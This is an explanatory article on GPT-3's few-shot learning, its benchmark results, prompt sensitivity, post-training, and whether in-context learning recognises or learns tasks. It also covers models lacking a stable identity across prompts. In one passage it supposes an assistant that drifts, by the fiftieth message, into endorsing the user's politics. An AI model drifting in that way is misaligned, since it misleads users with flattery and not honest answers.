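# Few-shot learning in GPT-3, and why language models do not keep a stable identity or set of beliefs

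## GPT-3 and two observations from 2020

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. OpenAI introduced it in 2020. Two observations from that year were about how much the text a user types determines what GPT-3 writes back. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in that text, and it had no fixed identity or opinions of its own.

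Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported the first observation as their main result. The usual way to get a language model to do one task well had been fine-tuning, or further training on thousands of examples of the task, which changes the numbers inside the network. Brown and colleagues left those numbers alone and put the task into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. For grammar correction, the prompt began "Poor English input: I eated the purple berries", followed on the next line by "Good English output: I ate the purple berries". After examples like this, GPT-3 wrote the next "good English" lines itself, although only the labels and examples in the prompt indicated that the task was to correct grammar. Its corrections were imperfect. In one clumsy sentence about renting a house cheap, it fixed the word order but dropped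 the word "cheap".

This is called few-shot learning. It is one kind of in-context learning, in which a model's performance on a task changes only because of the text in its context. With few-shot learning, GPT-3 matched fine-tuned models on some benchmarks and did little better than chance on others.

Amanda Askell, a co-author of that paper and then a research scientist at OpenAI, made the second observation in July 2020. Her essay appeared in *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, a collection of short pieces by nine philosophers on the website Daily Nous. She wrote that if the prompt is "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", GPT-3 refers to itself as Sarah and writes favourably about science. If the prompt is "Hi I'm Bob and I think science is all nonsense", it writes as Bob and dismisses science. She concluded that GPT-3 "lacks a coherent identity or belief state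 across contexts", and attributed this to its training on text written by many different agents.

This is thin evidence. The essay doesn't give the number of trials, and its two prompts change both the name and the opinion, so we can't tell whether a new name alone would change the view of science. Others described much the same behavior, though. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, wrote in the same collection that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent and was closer to a chameleon that can take on the shape of many agents. *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, a forum post from August 2020, compared the model to a library, where books by different authors can contradict each other without anything being wrong. Askell later worked on giving models a stable character. By 2025, according to a letter in Daily Nous' *Philosophers and Anthropic's Claude* (2025), she headed "character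 training" at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In her essay, Askell is also enthusiastic about in-context learning. She gave GPT-3 a task in Roish, a language she had made up, and its first output followed the rule. Her two observations appear a few paragraphs apart and concern the same model. In both, the network stays the same and only the prompt changes. Perhaps they have the same cause, and a model that adapts to whatever its prompt contains will adapt its name and opinions along with its task. Whether this is right depends on how a language model works.

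### From tokens to text

GPT-3 does not operate on sentences or ideas. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, defines as units such as a word or a piece of a word. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | context)

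The bar means "given", and the context is all the text the model has received or produced so far and can still use. After the words "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", a good model gives "Bob" a high probability. As Brown and colleagues point out about this kind of test, it also gives some probability to other words that could validly continue the paragraph.

A program then picks one token from this distribution, often partly at random, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many such steps:

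p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model's output becomes part of the context for everything after it, and the formula treats those tokens the same as tokens a person typed. Because the pick is random, the same prompt can yield different answers, so one contradiction between two runs with different prompts does not prove that the change of prompt caused it.

The probabilities come from the network's weights, also called parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. During training, a program runs real text through the network and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Mathematically, it reduces the average of −log p(next token | context). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. About 60 percent came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and the rest from other web pages, two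 collections of books and English-language Wikipedia. The weights stay fixed after training. The network uses the same weights for Sarah's prompt and Bob's prompt, so any systematic difference between the outputs must come from the context.

A model's context window is the amount of context it can use at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for software developers, compares it to a working memory and contrasts it with the large body of text used in training. The window has to hold both the prompt and the model's response. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, or about five pages by Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages. Newer models can use far more. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* describes a limit nearly 500 times as large as GPT-3's.

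Attention is the operation through which earlier tokens affect later ones. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and at each of them every token has a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers, which the layer updates. To do so it computes three shorter vectors per token: a query q, a key k and a value v. For token i, it multiplies the query of i with the key of each token j up to and including i, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

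aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ≤ᵢ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the short vectors, 128 in GPT-3. The layer then multiplies each value vⱼ by its share aᵢⱼ and uses the sum to update token i. A token whose key fits the query well contributes a lot, no matter how far back it is, so "Sarah" in the first line can directly affect a name many lines later. Each layer of GPT-3 runs 96 of these calculations in parallel, and in alternate layers they cover only a band of nearby tokens. The vectors the network computes while processing a text are called its activations, and unlike the weights, they differ from one text to the next.

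### Base models and assistants

The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text. People who know language models only as chatbots may find its behaviour odd. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. This is a reasonable guess at what follows such a line on some web page, but it is useless as an answer.

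Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tried to close this gap in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started with GPT-3 and added what people now call post-training, in three steps. First, contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model again, so that it produced outputs the reward model scored highly.

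OpenAI called the result InstructGPT, and it answered the Moon question in a sentence about people who went there and sent back pictures. Contractors preferred its outputs to those of the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt about 71 percent of the time. The architecture had not changed. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the procedure used less than 2 percent as much computation and data as the original training, and suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This is OpenAI's interpretation, but the small amount of additional training makes it plausible.

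Post-training also changes how the model treats its input. According to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's current models can still continue any text, but the company has fine-tuned them on conversations whose messages are labeled by source and has designed them to play only the assistant. Instructions from OpenAI or an application's developer, commonly called the system prompt, can precede the user's first message. OpenAI trains its models to give these instructions priority over the user's requests, although it acknowledges that the models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. The assistant's own earlier messages have no authority as instructions, but they remain in the context and so still affect the probabilities of what comes next.

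This limits how far Askell's test applies to current systems. For GPT-3, "Hi, I'm Sarah" is the beginning of a text with no marked author, so continuing in Sarah's voice is sensible. An assistant receives the same words in a message labelled as the user's, and its training makes a reply to Sarah more likely. A more telling test for an assistant is whether it keeps the same character and gives the same answers whatever came before in the user's messages or the system prompt.

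### Across contexts and within one

Askell's phrase "across contexts" refers to a comparison between separate prompts, with nothing carried over from one to the next. GPT-3 is inconsistent in this sense because the speaker and the opinions differ between prompts. Consistency within a context, by contrast, means keeping the same identity and giving the same answers from the start of one conversation or document to its end.

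In their section on limitations, Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3's samples, too, sometimes "start to lose coherence over sufficiently long passages, contradict themselves", and occasionally include sentences that don't follow from the text before them. They didn't report how often this happened, but they promised to release 500 unselected samples, generated without a prompt, so that readers could judge for themselves. Because there was no prompt, a contradiction in one of these samples can't come from a user swapping Sarah for Bob. They conjectured that GPT-3's weaknesses in general might come partly from its training objective, which weights every token equally, regardless of its importance. A word that contradicts the first page would then carry no more weight in training than a comma.

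The two failures are easy to confuse. If Askell had written "throughout the context" instead, a claim about different prompts would have become a claim about one long text. The mathematics doesn't distinguish them either, because every added token makes a new context. The thousandth line of a conversation and a new prompt both just involve a different context in p(next token | context). The difference is where the text came from. Between Sarah's prompt and Bob's, somebody replaced all of it. In a long conversation, the opening lines are still part of the input, but the model contradicts them under the influence of later text, much of which it wrote itself.

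A model can also pass one test and fail the other. Suppose GPT-3 receives the Sarah prompt and writes as Sarah, fond of science, until its context window is full. It is perfectly consistent within that context, but Askell's point still holds because the other prompt would have produced Bob. Or suppose an assistant introduces itself identically in a thousand new conversations, but in each of them is endorsing the user's politics by the fiftieth message. A researcher who compared only the opening replies would call it stable. Detecting this change requires asking the same question early and late in a single conversation, while detecting Askell's kind of failure requires asking the same question after many different prompts. The following sections therefore treat the two kinds of instability separately.

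A language model can seem to change character when it has only lost access to part of the conversation. When a conversation outgrows the context window, some of it has to be left out, possibly including the lines that established who was speaking. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT shortens long conversations, favoring the newest and most relevant material, and users may not know which parts the model can still use. If the assistant then forgets its assigned name, the name is probably no longer in its input.

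## Few-shot learning and how it differs from fine-tuning

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three settings, which differ in the number of worked examples in the prompt, written K. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction in ordinary language and no examples. A one-shot prompt adds a single example. A few-shot prompt usually has between 10 and 100 examples, because that is how many fit into GPT-3's context window. It may leave out the instruction.

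For one of their tests, a program inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, and the model had to recover the word. A complete few-shot prompt for this test, with K = 3, could look like this:

```
Remove the extra symbols and write the word.
g.a!r/d e.n = garden
w!i.n/t e!r = winter
b/r.i!d g.e = bridge
m.a/r!k e.t =
```

The text stops after the last equals sign, and the correct continuation is "market". Deleting two of the three solved lines makes the prompt one-shot, and deleting all three makes it zero-shot. GPT-3 has no separate input for examples, so the solved lines are part of the text it continues.

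Brown and colleagues kept the one-shot setting separate because it is closest to how people often explain a task to each other, with an instruction and one example. They considered the zero-shot setting unfair in some cases because an instruction alone can be unclear even to a person. For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash doesn't know which columns it should have.

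### What lasts after the task is done

Fine-tuning on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of labeled examples produces a new set of weights. The result is in effect a different model, which does the task without examples in its prompt.

Few-shot learning does not change GPT-3's weights. The model processes the solved lines and completes the last one, but to clean up another word in a new prompt, the user has to supply the examples again. The advantage is that one network can do many tasks without anyone having to collect a large dataset for each. Brown and colleagues gave another reason to avoid fine-tuning. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in it, and then it scores well on the benchmark but worse on the task the benchmark is supposed to measure.

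In her essay in the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, Askell compared fine-tuning to cramming for an exam, after which the student does much better in that exam and possibly worse in others. In-context learning, she wrote, is like taking the exam after looking at the instructions and some sample questions, and GPT-3 can wander into a series of exam rooms and do fairly well in each. The comparison fits, except that a student, unlike GPT-3, will probably remember some of the sample questions the next day.

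The term "few-shot learning" is older than GPT-3. Machine-learning researchers used it for systems that learn, for example, to recognise a new kind of object from a handful of labelled pictures, usually after training on many small, similar tasks. Some of these systems adjust their weights on the new examples, which Brown and colleagues' definition rules out. They argued that the two uses are related because in both, a system first learns from a broad range of tasks and then adapts quickly to a new one. For GPT-3, that range of tasks was implicit in the training text rather than assembled by researchers.

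### The slow loop and the fast loop

Brown and colleagues described this as two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop is training. With θ for all the weights and η for a small step size, each step does roughly this:

θ ← θ − η ∇[−log p(next token | context)]

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a change of the weights would increase the error fastest, so the step moves them the opposite way. Together, these small steps produce a network with a wide range of skills. The inner loop takes place while the network processes a single text. The weights stay as they are, and the model computes

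p(answer | instruction, x₁, y₁, …, x_K, y_K, x)

where each x is a problem, each y its solution, and the final x the problem still to be solved. The only thing that "learns" here is the set of activations, which depends on the examples.

Training on web text can produce a useful inner loop because a single document sometimes repeats the same small task many times, as Brown and colleagues pointed out. A page might contain a list of French words with their English translations, or a column of sums. A network that uses the first nine lines of such a list will predict the tenth better than one that ignores them, so the outer loop favours weights that make use of earlier examples. Brown and colleagues called the two loops together "meta-learning" and the inner loop "in-context learning". Neither term specifies whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it already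 knows.

### GPT-3's scores

To find out how the inner loop depends on size, Brown and colleagues trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. All eight had the same context window and saw the same number of training tokens. For each test question, the team usually drew K examples at random from the benchmark's training set and put them in front of the question. When a question had several possible answers, they didn't ask the model to write one. They computed the probability that the model assigned to each option, in most cases adjusted for its length, and counted the most probable option as its choice. On three benchmarks they used a different correction:

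score = p(option | prompt) / p(option | "Answer:")

The denominator is the probability of the option when the prompt is just "Answer:", without the question. Dividing by it removes the advantage an option would get from being likely regardless of the question, perhaps because its words are common.

These are some of the results for the largest model, in percent unless marked otherwise:

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
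|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, questions about a passage (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions, general knowledge | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| SuperGLUE, average of eight language tests | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
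| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer, with a maximum of 100. On CoQA, the examples added only 3.5 points because GPT-3 could already do the task from an instruction. On TriviaQA, they added 6.9 points, and the few-shot score of 71.2 beat the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. Examples made a much bigger difference in removing inserted symbols, which GPT-3 could hardly do without them.

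GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy fell quickly as the number of digits increased. With 50 examples in the prompt, it got 80.2 percent of three-digit additions and 94.2 percent of three-digit subtractions right, but only 9 to 10 percent of five-digit problems. When it got a problem wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1. Word puzzles were hard for GPT-3 because it processes tokens, which cover about 0.7 of a word on average, rather than individual letters. With 100 examples, it solved 37.9 percent of words whose letters had been rotated and 15.1 percent of anagrams in which only the first and last letters kept their places, but no model of any size could reverse a word.

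On some tests the examples barely helped. In WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, about the same as the 50 percent expected from guessing. In ANLI, it must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3 scored 36.8 percent on the first round with examples and 34.6 without, when guessing would score about 33. Brown and colleagues suspected, but didn't test, that GPT-3's architecture was part of the problem, because both tests require comparing two pieces of text and a token in GPT-3 can draw only on the tokens before it, while some other networks let every token draw on the whole text.

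#### Size and the value of examples

According to the paper, larger models gained more from examples. The difference was most dramatic when the task was to recover a word by removing symbols inserted between its letters. With examples, the smallest model solved 0.1 percent of the words, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 11.0 percent, the 13-billion model 27.3 percent and the full GPT-3 67.2 percent. But this task exaggerates the pattern, because small models fail at it with or without examples and so show almost no gain. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, is a better measure because even the smallest model improved on it. Examples raised that model's average score by 9.6 points, compared with 15.0 for the largest. The growth in between was uneven, and the 2.7-billion model gained more (14.2) than the 13-billion one (12.5). The gain therefore tends to grow with model size, but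 much more gently on ordinary language tests than on the word puzzle.

#### Had GPT-3 seen the answers?

When a model is trained on a large part of the web, its training data may include the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps before training GPT-3, but a bug in their filter missed some, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They therefore made a "clean" version of each benchmark by dropping every item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, and scored GPT-3 again. This check flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores barely changed.

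The exceptions included PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, where the score fell by 3 points on the clean items. In the Winograd test, which is about what a pronoun refers to, 132 of the 273 items were in the training data. The team marked both results with an asterisk. They didn't report several language-modeling benchmarks because the training data contained nearly all of the benchmarks' text. They also searched the training data for their three-digit arithmetic problems and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, too few to explain the scores.

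This is reasonably good evidence that GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. As the team acknowledged, though, the clean items might be easier than the rest, which would hide some effect of memorisation. The check also detects only copies of the test items, so it would not flag a training page with different problems of the same type.

### The dispute over what the scores meant

In *GPT-3*, a post subtitled "a disappointing paper" and written just after the results came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) argued that the few-shot gains were modest and that the GPT-3 paper had hardly examined them. The paper had many graphs of performance against model size, but he found only two of performance against K, the number of examples in the prompt. On the one for SuperGLUE, he saw an improvement from the first example and then "a pretty flat line".

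The SuperGLUE results support his claim. The first example added 10.7 points to GPT-3's average, and going from one example to 32 added only another 4.3. But the claim doesn't hold for every task. Going from one example to many raised scores by 16 points on WebQuestions and by almost 22 on removing inserted symbols. How much the later examples contribute depends a lot on the task, so an average over eight language tests isn't a good guide to other tasks.

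He also thought arithmetic was a strange way to demonstrate few-shot learning. The team used 50 solved sums, and he asked what a model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the first 49. In the test he found most interesting, GPT-3 was given the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", and had to use it in a sentence. The paper reported success based on only five sentences, all of them plausible, and gave no score or comparison with smaller models.

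In the discussion under the post, he added the practical objection that, in his own work, spending a few days preparing a dataset and fine-tuning a model on it worked better than anything he could do without that dataset. He did not expect larger models to close the gap, because few-shot performance on many benchmarks had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, and on others the results were too noisy to show a trend.

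Several readers disagreed. One had expected bigger models to be better, but hadn't quite believed it until someone built one. Another replied that the post confused how useful a result is with how much we learn from it, and that the paper's purpose was to find out what happens when researchers scale up an existing method a hundredfold. The same reader listed eight tasks, including arithmetic, symbol removal and the third round of ANLI, on which small models made little or no progress but larger ones improved sharply. If abilities can appear this suddenly, a flat performance curve doesn't show that larger models will fail at a task. The jumps looked like noise to nostalgebraist.

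Noise is a poor explanation for the results on some of these tasks. Brown and colleagues tested symbol removal on 10,000 words, and a rise from 27 to 67 percent on that many items can't be an accident. On the third round of ANLI, GPT-3 scored about 40 percent while the smaller models stayed close to 33, and they estimated the standard deviation at 1.2 points. Caution is more reasonable where a curve rises unevenly, as some of the SuperGLUE curves do. These graphs don't show what a still larger model would do.

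Nostalgebraist later still endorsed most of his criticism and was unimpressed that a model with 175 billion parameters could do about as well as BERT, an older fine-tuned model with roughly 300 million. However, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake BERT on SuperGLUE, while BERT had trained on 125,000. He withdrew his claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting of its kind imaginable. He had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts in practice, so OpenAI's release of GPT-3 as a commercial service surprised him. He repeated his criticism at greater length in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft that he no longer fully endorsed when he published it.

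### How much the wording and the choice of examples matter

The scores in the table depend on the prompts used. In LAMBADA, for example, the missing word is always the last word of a sentence, but a model that simply continues the text may start a longer phrase. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions with an arrow before the answer. With several examples in this format, GPT-3's accuracy rose by 10 points. With one example it fell by almost 4, perhaps because one was not enough to make the pattern clear. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points.

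More examples can also reduce accuracy. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0 percent right with one example and 55.5 percent with 50. Sometimes examples mainly establish what kind of document the model should write. Given only the first sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and continued with replies. The team had to put three earlier articles in the prompt before the model reliably wrote news.

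By 2023, undergraduates were being taught about this sensitivity. A guest lecture at the University of Washington that year cited *Calibrate Before Use*, a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which found that accuracy varies widely with the choice of examples, their order, the template, and the words used as labels. The lecture advised students to choose a format that resembles ordinary text the model may have seen in training. Brown and colleagues had done something similar when they replaced the labels 0 and 1 with "False" and "True".

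Their procedure also obscured how much results depend on the choice and order of examples. On most tasks they drew new examples for every question, so the final score is an average over many selections and orders. Someone who reuses one prompt gets only one selection and order, which may be a bad one. Even four examples can be arranged in 24 different orders. If a task has two equally common labels, four random examples will all have the same label one time in eight, leaving the prompt with no example of the other label.

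*Ask Me in a Different Way*, a research summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers tried to pick the best of 12 prompt formats using only a few labelled examples. They used cross-validation, which means holding back some of the examples and checking how well the model predicts them with each format. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, mean accuracy across the formats was about 54 percent, and the best format reached about 60 percent. Cross-validation picked a format that scored about 55 percent, so the few examples were not enough to identify the best one.

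When a benchmark came with separate development data, Brown and colleagues used that data to choose the best value of K, the number of examples in the prompt, for the test. This took more labelled examples than the prompt contains, so some of their 2020 results are weaker evidence of what a few examples can do. A user with only 20 examples can't choose K this way and should expect somewhat lower scores.

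Zero-shot scores also depend on wording, so part of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot may be due to poor instructions. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) reported in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that zero-shot prompts could significantly outperform few-shot prompts on GPT-3. They concluded that in such cases the examples had mostly served to locate a task the model had already learned. Wording may also partly explain GPT-3's poor result on WiC, although Brown and colleagues had tried several phrasings without success. A reader of nostalgebraist's post linked to a prompt that reportedly closed half of the gap without fine-tuning, but the claim comes from a wiki page, not a controlled comparison.

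### Longer prompts and trained assistants

The limit on K, the number of examples in the prompt, is one of two conditions of the 2020 experiments that no longer hold. Brown and colleagues stopped at 32 examples on SuperGLUE because more would not reliably fit into GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. One reader of the post wondered whether 500 examples might be enough for GPT-3 to master four-digit addition, but the window was too small to test this. Some newer models have million-token windows, which can hold thousands of examples. A prompt can now contain as many examples as a small fine-tuning dataset, which makes few-shot learning and fine-tuning less distinct in practice, although the model still loses the examples when the context ends.

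The 2020 curves are a poor basis for guessing whether accuracy keeps rising with that many examples. Brown and colleagues found that a larger K was usually but not always better. Gains on SuperGLUE had already slowed by 32 examples, while accuracy on the word puzzle was still improving.

The other condition is that GPT-3 was a base model, which had to infer from the text alone that someone wanted an answer and in what form. Examples help with this, but in the InstructGPT comparison a few-shot prompt closed only part of the gap between GPT-3 and the post-trained model, whose users didn't have to write any examples. That comparison used everyday requests, so it is weak evidence about tasks like the symbol puzzle, where GPT-3 scored 8 percent with an instruction alone and the examples accounted for most of its accuracy.

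## Whether the model learns a task or recognises it

Examples in a prompt may raise GPT-3's score in either of two ways. In task recognition, they show which task the user wants, out of those the model can already do. In task learning, they teach the model a new mapping from inputs to outputs. Three English words with their French translations can get a model to translate, but they can't teach it French, so if it translates a fourth word correctly, it must have recognised the task. If a prompt instead labels film reviews "foo" or "bar", the model has to learn what the labels mean from the examples, because ordinary text doesn't use "foo" to mean a good review.

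Brown and colleagues didn't know how much of GPT-3's few-shot performance was learning in this sense, and listed this uncertainty as a limitation. They described a spectrum that starts with training text containing examples just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in a new format, or adapts to a style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They suspected that GPT-3's place on the spectrum varies from task to task, and said it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either.

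### From translation to Roish

Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, since a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach a language. The same reasoning applies to general knowledge. Examples nearly tripled GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, even though they rarely contained the answers to the questions being tested. They probably showed the model what form the answer should take, such as a short name instead of a sentence. So even a very large gain from examples doesn't show that the model learned a new task.

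The GPT-3 team thought the word puzzles were more likely to involve real learning, because the model could rarely solve them without examples and such artificial tasks seemed unlikely to appear in its training text, though the team couldn't be certain. One puzzle rotates the letters of a word, so that "inevitably" becomes "lyinevitab". GPT-3 solved 3.7 percent of these with only an instruction, 21.7 percent with one example and 37.9 percent with 100. On anagrams that keep the first two and last two letters in place, it solved 8.9, 25.9 and 39.7 percent under the same three conditions.

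These scores alone don't show that GPT-3 learned the puzzles from the prompt. A low score without examples can also mean that the instruction failed to convey the task, and GPT-3 may have already seen anagrams in training, since the web has plenty of them. When asked to reverse words, GPT-3 almost always failed even with a hundred examples, which make the rule obvious to a human reader. The network could not carry out the procedure, and the examples did not change that.

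Using an invented word falls somewhere between learning a task and recognising one. Given a definition of "to screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", with a stray "h". It took the meaning from the prompt and the past-tense ending from the English in its training text.

Askell's invented language, Roish, is a similar case. In her essay in the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues, she wrote that GPT-3 was very unlikely to have encountered Roish before but had clearly seen enough similar patterns to identify the rule. Suppose an invented language forms its plurals by adding "mip". The ending is new and has to come from the prompt, but marking plurals with an ending is familiar from English. A model that adds "mip" to a new noun has learned the ending and recognised the practice. Askell asked whether GPT-3 was generalising to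 a new task or merely combining things it had already seen. Her single output can't settle this, and she had started to doubt that the two are easy to tell apart.

### Recognition as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave task recognition a mathematical form. They treated the task as a hidden variable and the model's prediction as an average over the tasks that the prompt might represent:

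p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all tasks in the training data. Bayes' rule gives the second factor:

p(task | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | task) × p(task)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(task) is the prior, the probability of the task before any examples.

Suppose that a model has seen only two tasks, doubling a number with prior 0.6 and squaring it with prior 0.4. Suppose also that 5 percent of examples are wrong and show the other task's answer. The example "2 to 4" fits both tasks equally well, so the probabilities stay where they were. The example "3 to 6" has probability 0.95 under doubling and 0.05 under squaring, which gives

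p(doubling | prompt) = (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97

The prediction for the number 5 changes accordingly:

| Examples so far | Doubling | Squaring | Answer 10 | Answer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 2 to 4, 3 to 6 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

One informative example makes one task nearly certain, and the model learns nothing about arithmetic in the process. But the calculation can't identify a task whose prior is zero. Adding 2 also turns 2 into 4, but its prior here is zero, so its probability stays at zero after any number of examples like "10 to 12".

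Xie and colleagues argued that a model learns to make this kind of inference from ordinary text. A biography typically gives a person's name, nationality and occupation in that order, and a model that infers the kind of document will predict the next word better. The hidden variable can be anything that stays the same through a document, including who wrote it. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigned the highest probability to "Polish".

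Such a prompt is nevertheless odd as text, because "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely comes straight after "German" in a biography. The main theorem concerns when the inference works despite these unnatural joins. In the paper's simplified model of language, the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one shrinks roughly as

exp(−n (s − e))

where n is the number of examples, s measures how strongly an average example favours the right task, and e bounds the misleading effect of the joins. If s is larger than e for every wrong task, enough examples will single out the right one. Longer examples increase s, so the inputs can help to identify the task even apart from their labels.

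To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created an artificial language with five hidden "concepts", each with its own rules for which token tends to follow which. They trained small networks on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, and prompted them with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Examples did not help when all the training documents came from one concept. They also did not help when the prompts used concepts absent from training, as the theory would suggest.

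Some of GPT-3's quirks also appeared in these tiny models. Changing the order of four examples altered accuracy by 10 to 40 points, and in some settings the models did worse with a few examples than with none, perhaps because the unfamiliar format initially interfered with their predictions. With 64 examples, a 12-layer transformer reached 81 percent accuracy and a 16-layer one reached 85 percent, although both predicted ordinary text in the artificial language equally well. The theory does not explain this gap, because it assumes a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly.

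The failure on new concepts is the most important result, but it's hard to extend to GPT-3. Training a network on five tasks does little to favour a general method for learning a sixth. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved under mild assumptions that a model can pick up a task efficiently from its context when the training data is a mixture of hidden tasks. They concluded that this is more about identifying the task than learning it. That conclusion also depends on treating the training data as a mixture of tasks.

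Recognition can be quick even with very many candidates. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a bound on the error that grows with log(N)/τ, where N is the number of candidates (components in the mixture) and τ is the length of the context. Squaring the number of candidates only doubles the bound. The survey also describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor on types of function they had not seen in training, so a model that fits a Bayesian description isn't always limited to a fixed list of familiar tasks.

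Real language models may not be Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence from that year that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, if such a learner draws imaginary examples from its own predictions and adds them to the data, its predictions should stay the same on average. If a model's predictions shift systematically, the formula can at best approximate what the model does. Sensitivity to the order of examples is further evidence of this, because order makes no difference in the doubling calculation.

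### The argument from random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) provided the best-known evidence for recognition in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Using 26 datasets and mostly 16 examples per prompt, they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Across 12 models, including GPT-3, accuracy typically fell by no more than about 5 percentage points. Changing other features of the examples, such as replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences, generally lowered accuracy more.

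As an argument for recognition, it runs as follows:

1. If a model learned the mapping from its examples, random labels would teach it the wrong mapping, and its accuracy would fall sharply.
2. Accuracy fell only slightly.
3. The examples still helped compared with having none, so something other than correct labels must have helped, such as the kind of input, the set of possible labels or the format.
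4. The mapping itself must therefore have come from training, and the examples only indicated which task to do.

The experiment supports the second and third steps well, but the first is doubtful. Random labels follow no consistent mapping, so they don't teach a wrong one. With two labels and 16 examples, about eight labels will be right and eight wrong. In a Bayesian calculation with a 5 percent error rate, each right label multiplies the odds of the usual meaning over the reversed one by 19, and each wrong label divides them by 19. Eight of each cancel out, leaving the odds where they were before the examples. A model that can learn new mappings would then behave like one that can't.

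The fourth step also generalises from tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review, for which training text provides abundant evidence. It may not hold for tasks for which the model has not already learned a mapping.

### Flipped and unrelated labels

A better test uses labels that are consistently wrong. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the examples, so that every positive review was marked "negative" and the reverse, but still scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples would keep its high score, while one that follows them would fall below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Small models' scores barely changed. The score of code-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from about 90 percent to 22.5 percent, which on two-label tasks means it followed the flipped labels more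 than three quarters of the time.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", and larger models again did better. Further training on instructions helped models use unrelated labels, but made them less likely to go against the usual meaning of familiar ones.

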